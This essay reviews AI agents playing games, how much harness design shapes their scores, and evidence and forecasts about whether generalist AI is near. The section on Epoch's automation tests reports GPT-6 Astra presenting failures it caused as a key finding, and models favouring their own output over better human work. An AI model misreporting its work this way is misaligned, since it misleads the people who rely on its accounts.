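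The games also suit this way of learning unusually well. They are deterministic, so a key that rotates an object once will do so every time in the same situation, and one observation can be enough to establish a rule. If the key worked only 70% of the time, the player would have to press it repeatedly to find that out. Nothing changes between moves, so an agent can think for as long as it likes before each one. The designers wanted people to finish within about 20 minutes, so no game tests whether an agent can build up a skill over days.

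ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3, before any model had come close to a perfect score, that one would not prove AGI. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas.

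## How much do scores depend on the interface between agent and game?

An interface can change a score enormously if it does part of the agent's work, but only renaming the buttons can leave the score almost unchanged. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed how much can depend on what a harness lets a model remember. Other harnesses replace the screen with an exact text description, let the model make a long walk with one command, or pause the game while the model thinks. Luo and colleagues point out that a fair comparison of two agents has to identify which parts of the perceiving, planning, remembering and acting each agent does itself.

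| What varies | More help | Less help | What the help replaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Text listing objects and their positions | Pictures of the screen | Recognising objects and judging distances |
| Action | Programs, or commands such as "walk to this spot" | Single key presses and mouse movements | Steering, timing and finding a route |
| Clock | The game pauses while the model thinks | The game keeps running | Reacting quickly |
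| Memory | Saved notes and earlier reasoning | The last few screens | Working out the same thing again |
| Knowledge of the game | Rules or a guide in the prompt, or walkthroughs in the training data | An unfamiliar game without instructions | Discovering rules and goals |

A model's knowledge from training affects scores much as the interface does, though it is not strictly part of the interface. A harness can supply the same information in a prompt.

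### Four agents against the Ender Dragon

To finish Minecraft, a player must make tools, collect rare items from monsters in the Nether, find an underground stronghold, open its portal to the End, and kill the Ender Dragon there. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes how four agents from Google DeepMind did this in 27 hours and 14 minutes, starting with nothing in a randomly generated world.

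Each agent controlled one player by writing short programs for Mineflayer, an open-source library for Minecraft bots. A program might tell the player to walk to certain coordinates and mine all the iron ore within 16 blocks. A Mineflayer plugin planned routes around obstacles. When a program ended, the agent read a text report of the player's position, health, belongings and any errors, then wrote the next program. Half the programs ran for less than 34 seconds. The agents also had the tools they use for software work, including a shared memory for notes. The researchers gave them a one-paragraph goal but no strategy or roles.

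The agents soon divided the work through the game's chat, and after 1 hour and 42 minutes they had opened a portal to the Nether. Bringing back blaze powder, which they needed to find the stronghold, took more than six hours. One agent's player burned to death while carrying twelve units of it, and a monster's fireball destroyed another pile of items. An agent then threw two Eyes of Ender from different places. The Eyes fly towards the stronghold, so the agent's program recorded each flight and calculated where the two lines crossed. The search covered more than a kilometre, and the calculated point was 43 metres from the portal room.

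The team opened the portal to the End after 13 hours and 17 minutes, then spent nearly 14 hours on the dragon, which killed their players 69 times. About 21 hours into the run, one agent pointed out that ten crystals on tall pillars kept restoring the dragon's health, and that the players could reach them by stacking dirt. Minecraft guides usually explain the crystals, so Gemini's training data probably covered them, but the team fought the dragon for more than seven hours before taking them into account. The dragon died 39 minutes after the last crystal was destroyed. By then the agents had written 2,783 programs and their players had died 605 times. The run cost about $520 at the model's introductory price.

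The run is good evidence that current agents can pursue one goal for more than a day. Cyberpunk 2077 shows its player the next objective, which helped Lumine 2. Minecraft does not, so these agents had to keep track of their own progress. Their notes and code made this easier. One agent found a fault in Mineflayer's crafting function 19 minutes into the run, and 655 of the team's programs contain a function that corrects it. When a player drowned with all twelve Eyes of Ender, two agents told a third exactly where the items were and when they would vanish. The third agent's player collected them with two and a half minutes to spare.

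The run provides much less evidence about perception and control. Mineflayer reports blocks hidden behind solid rock and the dragon's internal state, which no human player can see. It also reduces the number of decisions an agent has to make. At five commands a second, Lumine 2's rate, 27 hours of play would take about 490,000 decisions per player, whereas these agents wrote about 700 programs each. The team had diamonds within two hours, while Dreamer 4, which saw only the screen, hardly ever found one in an hour of play. Much of that difference probably comes from the interface, though Gemini is also a far larger model with much more knowledge of the game.

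The run is also weak evidence of reliability. On average, a player died every 2.7 minutes. Death in Minecraft is rarely final, because the player returns to a bed and can often recover lost items, so a persistent team can succeed despite constant mistakes. Monsters also do less damage on the Easy setting. Faldor and colleagues report that this was the first run they launched, so they did not pick the best of many, but one run can't show how often the team would succeed. The run wasn't especially fast either. People take a median of 45 hours to finish the game, according to HowLongToBeat, while the four agents' players spent a combined 109 hours.

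The claim to be first to kill Minecraft's dragon depends on the interface. Two hobby projects had already reported killing it. One gave a single Claude Opus 5 agent 37 high-level Minecraft tools, and the other played on the Peaceful setting in a fixed world chosen for fast completion. Faldor and colleagues count their run as the first without such game-specific tools, beyond the standard Mineflayer library.

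### A hundred new games, with the clock paused

AI GameStore gives agents much less help. Ying and colleagues had a language model write simplified versions of 100 popular games from Apple's App Store and Steam, then spent about half an hour refining each by hand. The new versions have their own layouts and levels, so a model can't rely on walkthroughs of the originals, but the prompt does describe each game.

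The 106 people each played ten games in real time. For the models, the harness paused the game every second. During each pause, the model received recent screenshots, its notes and its latest actions, then chose key presses for each of five steps in the next second. Many models took at least 20 minutes to play two minutes of a game.

The best of the seven models reached 8.5% of the median person's score by geometric mean. This average includes the 30–40% of games on which the models scored near zero. If a model got the minimum of 1% on 35 of the games, an overall score of 8.5% would imply a geometric mean of about 27% on the other 65. The models therefore did moderately poorly on most of the games and failed almost completely on the rest. GPT-5.2, for example, repeatedly tried to pour coloured liquid into a tube where the rules did not allow it, and in a game based on Angry Birds it sometimes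 fired away from the targets.

Slow reactions can't be the main cause of such results, even though the model commits to a full second of play without seeing what happens. Ying and colleagues checked this by looking only at games that need little precise timing, such as puzzles and turn-based games. The models scored between 5.9% and 8.2% on these games, about the same as on the full set. They did best on games that mainly test vision, at 15.5%, and much worse on those that mainly test planning, at 3.6%. The planning figure is uncertain because only four games fall into that group.

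All seven models date from 2025, and much stronger ones have replaced them. In the paper's newest result, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 12.5% on the ten public games running Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 5.9% on those games in the ordinary harness. Ying and colleagues take this as evidence that a stronger harness can raise scores. But the model also changed, and the 95% interval for Opus 4.5 on those games runs from 2% to 17%, so the difference may be due to chance.

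Such results can quickly go out of date. The research group Epoch AI found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played the board game Earthborne Rangers far worse than an expert. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, Epoch AI has seen frontier models score above the median person on average.

### The same models with two sets of controls

The cleanest way to measure an interface's effect is to change it and keep the model the same. *GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) did this with five models on 170 tasks in 34 browser games. Each model played with two interfaces. In one, it chose key presses, clicks and screen coordinates. In the other, it chose named actions such as "jump", which software translated into the right keys. The table gives their average progress from each task's starting score to its target.

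| Model | Keys and mouse | Named actions |
|---|---|---|
| Seed-1.8 | 39.8% | 39.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.3% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 33.6% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 31.4% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 30.8% | 30.6% |

The choice of controls made almost no difference to the scores. When Ouyang and colleagues repeated the whole test ten times with two of the models, the averages typically varied by about one percentage point between runs, so most of the differences in the table could be noise. With either set of controls, the model saw the same screenshots, the game paused while it chose its next command, and each step allowed only one. Named actions meant the model didn't have to find the right key or coordinates, but it still had to decide when to jump. Mineflayer's "walk to these coordinates" command replaces many such decisions.

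More memory also had little effect. Ouyang and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-235B a record of its last two rounds of play. Its progress rose from 30.0% to 30.6% with named actions and fell from 30.3% to 28.7% with keys and mouse. The researchers suggest that a list of raw clicks and key presses is hard to interpret later. One likely reason memory mattered much more in ARC-AGI-3 is that GameWorld's prompt explains each game's rules and controls, so a model has fewer discoveries to remember.

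In a separate version of the test, the game kept running while the model thought. The two Qwen models made 33–34% progress, slightly more than with the clock paused. Both versions allowed the same number of actions per run, but runs contained more play when the game didn't pause, so the higher scores don't show that the models coped well with time pressure. Ouyang and colleagues warn against comparing the two sets of scores.

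Within the same limit of 100 actions, a student who had never played the games made 64% progress and another who had practised them made 83%, while the best model made 42%. These are only two people, but the gap between the novice and the best model is far larger than any effect of the controls.

### Why Pokémon runs are hard to compare

Pokémon Red became an informal test of language models in 2025, when Anthropic streamed Claude's attempts to finish it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed an overlay to make sense of the game's simple graphics, according to Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*. In May 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished the sister game, Pokémon Blue, while Claude was still stuck, but Gemini had a stronger harness. Earlier Gemini runs had a map, data on which squares the player could cross, and helper agents that found routes and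 solved boulder puzzles, according to the LessWrong post *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon*. Gemini later finished the game without these aids, though it could still write its own route-finding programs. That later win is much better evidence of what the model itself could do.

Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026. Its predecessor, Opus 4.6, had spent months in a cave called Victory Road, where the player has to push boulders onto switches. It usually overlooked the switches or dismissed them as decoration. Before the new run, the developer had added tools for zooming in on the screen and saving screenshots, and had let the model enter longer sequences of button presses. Nobody ran the older models with these additions, so the effect of each is unknown. However, Opus 4.7 could see the switches without zooming in, which suggests that better vision was the decisive change.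 It was also lucky to have thrown away an item that would have let it leave caves early. Earlier versions often left early and lost their progress on the puzzles.

The number of steps is a poor measure of progress when an agent can enter many moves in one step. *SpeedrunBench* (2026) counts frames of game time instead. Claude Opus 5 earned the first badge in Pokémon Blue after 160,021 frames, or about 45 minutes of play. GPT-5.6 Sol took 283,474 frames and Grok 4.6 took 477,140. The human record is about 40,435 frames, or 11 minutes. All three models would have scored the same on a test that recorded only whether they earned the badge.

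Better models need less help from the interface. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Red, from screenshots alone, with no map or navigation aids. Anthropic published no code or step count. In *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, the blogger qingze describes building a similar harness, with which Fable 5 earned the first badge in 1,785 turns for $65.40. This supports part of Anthropic's claim, but the run stopped after 2,000 turns, long before the end of the game.

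Some kinds of help are more useful to better models. When Anthropic let models save notes to files while playing the card game Slay the Spire, Fable 5 improved three times as much as Claude Opus 4.8. Because the effect depends on the model, no single correction can convert scores from one harness to another.

### What walkthroughs are worth

Fable 5's training data also included a great deal about Pokémon. In its FireRed run, the model wrote down the name of an item 141 turns before the game mentioned it. To measure how much such knowledge helped, qingze tested the same model and harness in *The Brave Wanderer* on a fan-made game released in January 2026. The game uses FireRed's engine but has a new story, and Fable 5's training data probably didn't include a guide to it.

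In 2,000 turns, Fable 5 covered what a person would play in 40–60 minutes, compared with two and a half to three hours' worth of play in FireRed. It learned the menus, fought battles and kept useful notes, but it navigated poorly. It walked past a building where Pokémon recover, and when it later had to go there for a quest, it could not find it again. It wrote 80% more text per turn than in FireRed, so the slower progress was not due to less thinking.

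The comparison suggests that memorised knowledge roughly tripled Fable 5's progress, but qingze ran each game only once. The new game also opens with a harder maze, so some of the difference probably comes from the game itself.

Putting knowledge in the prompt had a smaller effect in Epoch AI's test with Earthborne Rangers. Epoch AI gave three models detailed information about the game and all the advice an experienced player could think of. The models completed between 2 and 3.5 more of the 21 objectives, still far short of the expert's 20. Pokémon walkthroughs may help more because they tell the player where to go, while a player given strategy advice still has to work out how to apply it to each new position.

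### Writing a program that plays

A language model can also avoid slow reactions by writing a program that plays without it. In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) gave coding agents a description of a game, access to its basic observations and actions, and an empty file. Each agent experimented for as long as it liked and left a finished program in the file. The researchers then tested the program, without calling the model again, on maps or starting conditions that the agent had not seen.

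One of the games was an unpublished dungeon game, so the agents could not have read about it. Programs by GPT-6 Astra won 97.9% of the test games, compared with 85.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 84.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 39.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. When agents had to write the program in one attempt, without playing, the best averaged no more than 27%. Access to the game raised the success rate by 10 to 78 percentage points, depending on the model.

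The agents also wrote programs for StarCraft II, a real-time war game. Against its hardest built-in opponent, which has unfair advantages, Fable 5's programs won no games, while Astra's three programs won 16, 5 and 12 of 16 games. In Civilization, a long strategy game, all three of Astra's programs won all 16 of their games at the hardest setting tested.

Agents achieved much of this improvement by investigating how their programs behaved. In one StarCraft II session, an agent's program won only just before the time limit. The agent added code to log what the army was doing and found that the soldiers were wandering around because the program had no record of where the enemy's buildings were. It then wrote a systematic search of the map, and the program won the same scenario in a third of the time. But careful work did not always produce a good program. One GPT-5.6 Sol session on Civilization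 lasted about 190 hours, and the resulting program lost all 16 test games.

This is trial-and-error learning, but the agent changes lines of code instead of a network's weights. Like DQN and Agent57, it uses a general method to produce a separate specialist for each game. The specialists can also be narrow. Programs that Astra wrote to beat StarCraft II's "Elite" opponent won at most one of six games against a stronger opponent. The results are evidence of a general ability to build game-playing programs, but they do not show that the model could play the same games directly.

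### What counts as a fair test

People use maps and notes when they play games, and they write programs for tasks that are too repetitive to do by hand. AI agents used for real work combine a model with tools, so a test without tools would underestimate the system. Even a bare harness affects scores, as the dispute over lost reasoning in ARC-AGI-3 showed.

A harness that gives a model a lot of help can hide what the model lacks. *Research Notes*, an account of Pokémon runs in 2025, describes a plan for a second Claude that would receive a map and a goal and give the first one directions, and calls this "a lot of spoon-feeding". With enough help of this kind, Claude might have finished the game a year earlier, but viewers would have learned much less about its poor vision. Such help may also be unavailable elsewhere. People wrote Mineflayer for Minecraft, but a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen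 has no equivalent tool to list the objects behind the cupboard doors.

Which tools should count depends on what the test is for. To find out whether a system can do a particular job, testers should allow every tool it will have on the job. For general competence, it makes more sense to extend Chollet's rule for ARC-AGI-3 and leave out tools that people built for one game. Tools that the agent builds itself or could use for almost any task, such as a notebook or a programming language, would still count. By this standard, the Minecraft agents deserve credit for their shared notes and the functions they wrote, but not for seeing through rock or for Mineflayer's route planning. Faldor and colleagues did not repeat the run with only a screen, keyboard and mouse, so nobody knows how far the same agents would have got without that help.

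## Do the results support claims that generalist agents are near?

The results support the narrower claim that AI models are improving very quickly at long computer tasks whose results a program can check, with little sign yet of a slowdown. The evidence of such progress is much weaker for work that needs judgement, and weaker still for physical work. Forecasts of general AI are also hard to compare, because forecasters use similar words for different milestones.

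### Claims that general agents are close

*Reward is enough* (David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, 2021) proposed that learning to maximise reward in a rich enough environment could produce all the abilities associated with intelligence, including perception, language and social skill. Nando de Freitas, one of the DeepMind researchers behind Gato, emphasised scale instead. "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" he wrote on Twitter in May 2022, days after Gato's release. He thought the remaining work was to make such models bigger, faster and more efficient, with better memory and more kinds of data. The two claims give each other little support, since Gato learned entirely by imitation rather than by maximising reward.

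In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton argued that human data was reaching its limits and that new agents would become superhuman by "learning predominantly from experience". Developers now train language models partly this way, using RL after the models have learned from text. But most agents that play commercial games or control robots still learn mainly from recordings of people.

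*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, noted that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. In April 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought AGI was very likely within five years, and by October he expected it in two to three, according to the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (*从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现*, 2026). By AGI he means a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, its president, Greg Brockman, said AGI had already arrived, according to the newsletter Latent Space.

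### The sceptics

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in response to the excitement of May 2022 that scale was necessary but not sufficient. He thought machines still lacked a way to learn how the world works by watching it, as babies do. He later left Meta to start a company that develops world models.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that Gato and similar systems substituted enormous amounts of data for understanding, and that making them larger would not make them reliable. He also offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that AGI would not arrive by 2029. Musk would win if AI passed three of five tests, including working as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. That test still looks hard for robots, since π0.7 needed step-by-step coaching before it could use an air fryer.

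The ARC tests came from François Chollet's objection that skill at known tasks is poor evidence of intelligence. In 2024 he described language models as an off-ramp from the path to AGI. His foundation, ARC Prize, is more positive about GPT-6 Astra. In a post that Chollet reviewed before publication, it calls the model "meaningful progress towards generalization" but says it is not AGI.

### Predictions that failed

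LeCun made one of the sceptics' clearest errors. In a January 2022 interview, he said that no model trained on text alone would ever learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because nobody writes such things down. Language models were soon answering such questions correctly. ARC Prize expected that people would keep needing fewer moves than AI in unfamiliar games, but this held for only about six months after ARC-AGI-3 launched.

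De Freitas gave no deadline, so his claim can't strictly have failed, but the best later results came from language models trained partly with RL, not from a larger Gato. These models learned unfamiliar games faster than other agents. His list did include better memory, though, which made a great difference in ARC-AGI-3.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, first overestimated the pace of AI progress and later seems to have underestimated it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In August 2026, even under the group's most aggressive model, the chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 in November was less than 4%. By November the group believed this had happened, as Lifland, Halstead and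 colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

Both sides have made errors like these, so neither side's record is a good reason to accept its next forecast. The arguments have to be judged on their merits, and the case that general agents are near depends mainly on three of them.

### Does breadth lead to generality?

One argument is that general competence will follow because agents can perform more and more kinds of task. The premise is true. Gato performed about 600 tasks in 2022, and single networks have since learned to play parts of 134 commercial games or to do housework with several kinds of robot.

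But the argument also holds only if practice on many tasks makes an agent good at unfamiliar ones. The experiments support this only when the new task resembles the old ones. Newt's earlier training helped it learn related control tasks, while Gato's did not help it learn Boxing. Training on more tasks of the same kinds would not remove this limit.

Language models are better evidence that generalist agents are near, because their breadth comes from text about almost everything. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (November 2026), Mollick described giving Anthropic's newest model tasks that no benchmark contains. He asked it to turn a tiny keyboard with light-up keys into a game console, for which he knew of no public instructions. The model learned how to operate the lights, knob and joystick by examining the keyboard's software, then wrote six games, which worked the first time.

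The model did less well on a website about a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but dull, and the second was a childish game about ringing bells. The model also wrote confident interpretations of poems without considering what Auden had said about them. It fixed each problem within minutes, but only after someone pointed it out.

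Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, also asked the model to plan a business that would need only 20 minutes of his time a month. The plan would have impressed him if a team of MBA students had written it. He stopped before testing whether the model could run the business, which is probably the harder part.

These are one person's trials, with no scoring or comparison group. They still suggest that a lack of breadth is no longer the main problem for work done entirely on a computer. The model could attempt everything Mollick asked, but it was weak in taste and in checking its own work. Physical work is different, and Mollick leaves it out of his definition of AGI.

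### Will more scale close the gap?

A second argument is that scores rise as developers use larger models and more computing power, so further increases should raise scores to human level. Scores do usually rise with scale, but the gains sometimes shrink quickly, as with the largest TD-MPC2 network.

The best-known trend of this kind comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, then has models attempt the same tasks. It describes a model's chance of success with a curve, which in simplified form is:

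$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs for the task, $\beta$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. At that rate, the horizon would grow tenfold in a year, to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by November 2027.

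Whatever the value of $\beta$, a model with a 27-hour horizon is reliable only on much shorter tasks, so the horizon does not mean that anyone can safely leave the model with three days of work. If $\beta$ is 1, for example, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person just under 7 hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes.

The doubling rate seems fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less certain. A plausible systematic error could make them 2.3 times too high or too low, so the true value of a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours. The true doubling time could also be different if METR's more skilled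 testers attempted the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

However, multiplying task length by the same factor does not always raise difficulty by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) examined 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Measuring progress by task length thus makes early progress look more impressive than it was. Recent progress is less in doubt, because beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of length.

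Nobody knows how long the trend will last. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, gives METR's older estimate of a doubling every seven months and attributes a likely slowdown to limits on how fast RL can grow. A developer that uses 1% of its computing power for RL can increase that amount fiftyfold without doubling its total computing power, but once RL uses half the total, it can't grow much faster than the total does. The post predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, but METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet.

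The larger difficulty is that this trend may not show progress toward general competence. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Both fields are well suited to RL because a program can check the answers, so the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to check.

METR has started to test models on tasks that need judgement. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the newest models' evaluation designs were "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.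 Models are therefore getting better at these tasks too, but the grades are too coarse to estimate a doubling time from.

Even within software, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), it is unclear what time horizon would let an AI company do without human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would. Extrapolating the trend in time horizons can't give a date for general competence until we know what horizon general competence requires.

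### What follows when a benchmark falls?

The third argument is that general intelligence must be close because AI keeps passing tests thought to require it. Language models went from below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 to nearly 100% in six months. Over a similar period, the best models went from struggling with the card game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Given this record, a prediction that AI will never be able to do a particular task will probably be proved wrong fairly soon.

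The claim that generalist agents are near rests on a weak premise, that these tests require general intelligence. Deep Blue showed that chess does not. ARC-AGI-3 provides stronger evidence for the claim, because a general-purpose model solved private games without software built for them. But its games have fixed rules, a definite way to win and no time pressure, so they leave much of what people do untested.

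The rising cost of hard tests also biases which ones researchers build. Having two specialists attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of work, which *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates would cost upwards of a million dollars. Tests of work that takes months would cost far more. Researchers may therefore run out of affordable tests that AI fails well before AI runs out of things it can't do. Sceptics would then have no low score to cite, but that would be weak evidence that agents have become generally competent.

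### Do games and benchmarks predict other work?

Epoch AI tested whether AI could do its staff's jobs. It gave six models 11 tasks from its work, including designing graphics, planning research projects and writing short articles, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

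Some of the mistakes were serious. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set other models' output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. That finding was wrong, however good the rest of the report was.

Epoch published a second round in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that, again, none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

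The "none of the tasks" result is less damning than it sounds. Before the October report, Epoch had removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch removes every task that AI masters, AI will always fail the tasks that remain. Two Claude models also analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would, though not as well as an employee. The average scores are more informative than the number of passes, and Fable 5.2's score of about 82% suggests quick improvement if the two rounds used the same tasks and grading.

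Performance on games is a poor guide to these results. The models that win at Slay the Spire and learn new puzzle games as efficiently as people still could not write a short research article to Epoch's standard. A game has a clear win condition, while much of the difficulty in research is deciding what would count as a good result. Broad benchmark indexes can also mislead, because they can hide uneven performance across fields. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee shows that Astra had the highest overall score at the time and a record score in mathematics, but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

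Epoch's results and METR's time horizon are compatible. METR counts a model as reaching a task length if it succeeds at tasks of that length half the time, and most of the tasks have checkable answers. Epoch asks whether it can stop checking the model's work. A model could double its time horizon several times and still not meet Epoch's standard if it kept making errors it didn't detect.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam says he thinks the gap between benchmarks and work is much larger than forecasters assume. He uses data that OpenAI and Google released about how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, horizons estimated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's. The benchmark-based estimate for the best models on 1 September was 26.7 hours, while the companies'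 own figures were around 12 and 9 minutes. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply.

This evidence is useful because it comes from real assignments, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The longer horizons are estimates of METR results, converted from scores on Epoch's index, rather than METR's own measurements. Some real assignments are also impossible or badly explained. If a fifth were impossible, no model could succeed more than 80% of the time, and even an excellent one would have an 80% horizon close to zero. Naam lists this among the objections to his analysis. The figures also leave out Anthropic, one of the leading companies, because it has not published comparable data.

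### Forecasts of different milestones

Metaculus, a forecasting website, has a long-running question about when the first "weakly general" AI will become publicly known. To qualify, a single system must pass a modest version of the Turing test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, and score at the 75th percentile in the mathematics part of the SAT, an American university entrance exam. It must also learn Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play. The wording, reproduced by Our World in Data (2023), also requires the system to be "unified", so that it could, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam question.

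The forecast was once 18 October 2025, according to *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a question on another forecasting site. AI had apparently still not passed the Atari test by that date. In February 2026, Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* reported Mollick's view that AI had met the other three requirements. He cited a different model for each (GPT-4.5, GPT-3 and GPT-4), though a single newer model could probably pass all three tests.

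The Atari test is hard for an RL agent that learns from scratch, because the limit of 100 hours is about a ninth of the standard Atari budget and rewards in Montezuma's Revenge are hard to find. A language model has an easier route, because the question limits how many SAT papers the system may have trained on, but not how many written guides to the game. A model that had memorised a map of all 24 rooms might therefore pass without being good at learning new games. In November 2025, forecasters on a separate Metaculus question, *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), expected AI to learn the game in under 30 minutes of play by 29 April 2026.

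Other forecasts concern milestones that have little to do with Atari.

| Milestone | What would count | Forecast or verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | One system passes three language and mathematics tests and explores Montezuma's Revenge | Once expected on 18 October 2025 |
| AGI, as Mollick defines it | As good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer | "Almost" reached in November 2026 |
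| AGI, as Hassabis defines it | All the cognitive abilities of the human mind | Two to three years from October 2026 |
| AGI, as ARC Prize defines it | Learns any skill a person can, as efficiently | Not reached by GPT-6 Astra |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (AI Futures Project) | A company would choose AI alone over the best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (AI Futures Project) | Better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

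These forecasts can differ without contradicting each other. An AI could replace a company's researchers without being able to cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, and a system that passed all four Metaculus tests might be useless as a researcher. Only ARC Prize's definition explicitly requires efficient learning, as the working definition of general competence does.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have changed quickly. In April 2026, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The November update made a bigger change. Its forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development, and its main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI.

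Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to predict when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. Simple extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to cases that matched METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027. Most of these methods rely on the same recent evidence from Anthropic, so their agreement is less reassuring than it would be if they were independent. The full model had also given a very low probability to an acceleration this large. The team looked for the reason but reached no firm conclusion, so it is hard to know how far to trust the model's predictions of what comes next.

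METR is uncertain about its estimate and would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace. A figure near 1.3 would be much weaker evidence for a date in 2027. Outsiders can't easily narrow this range. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.
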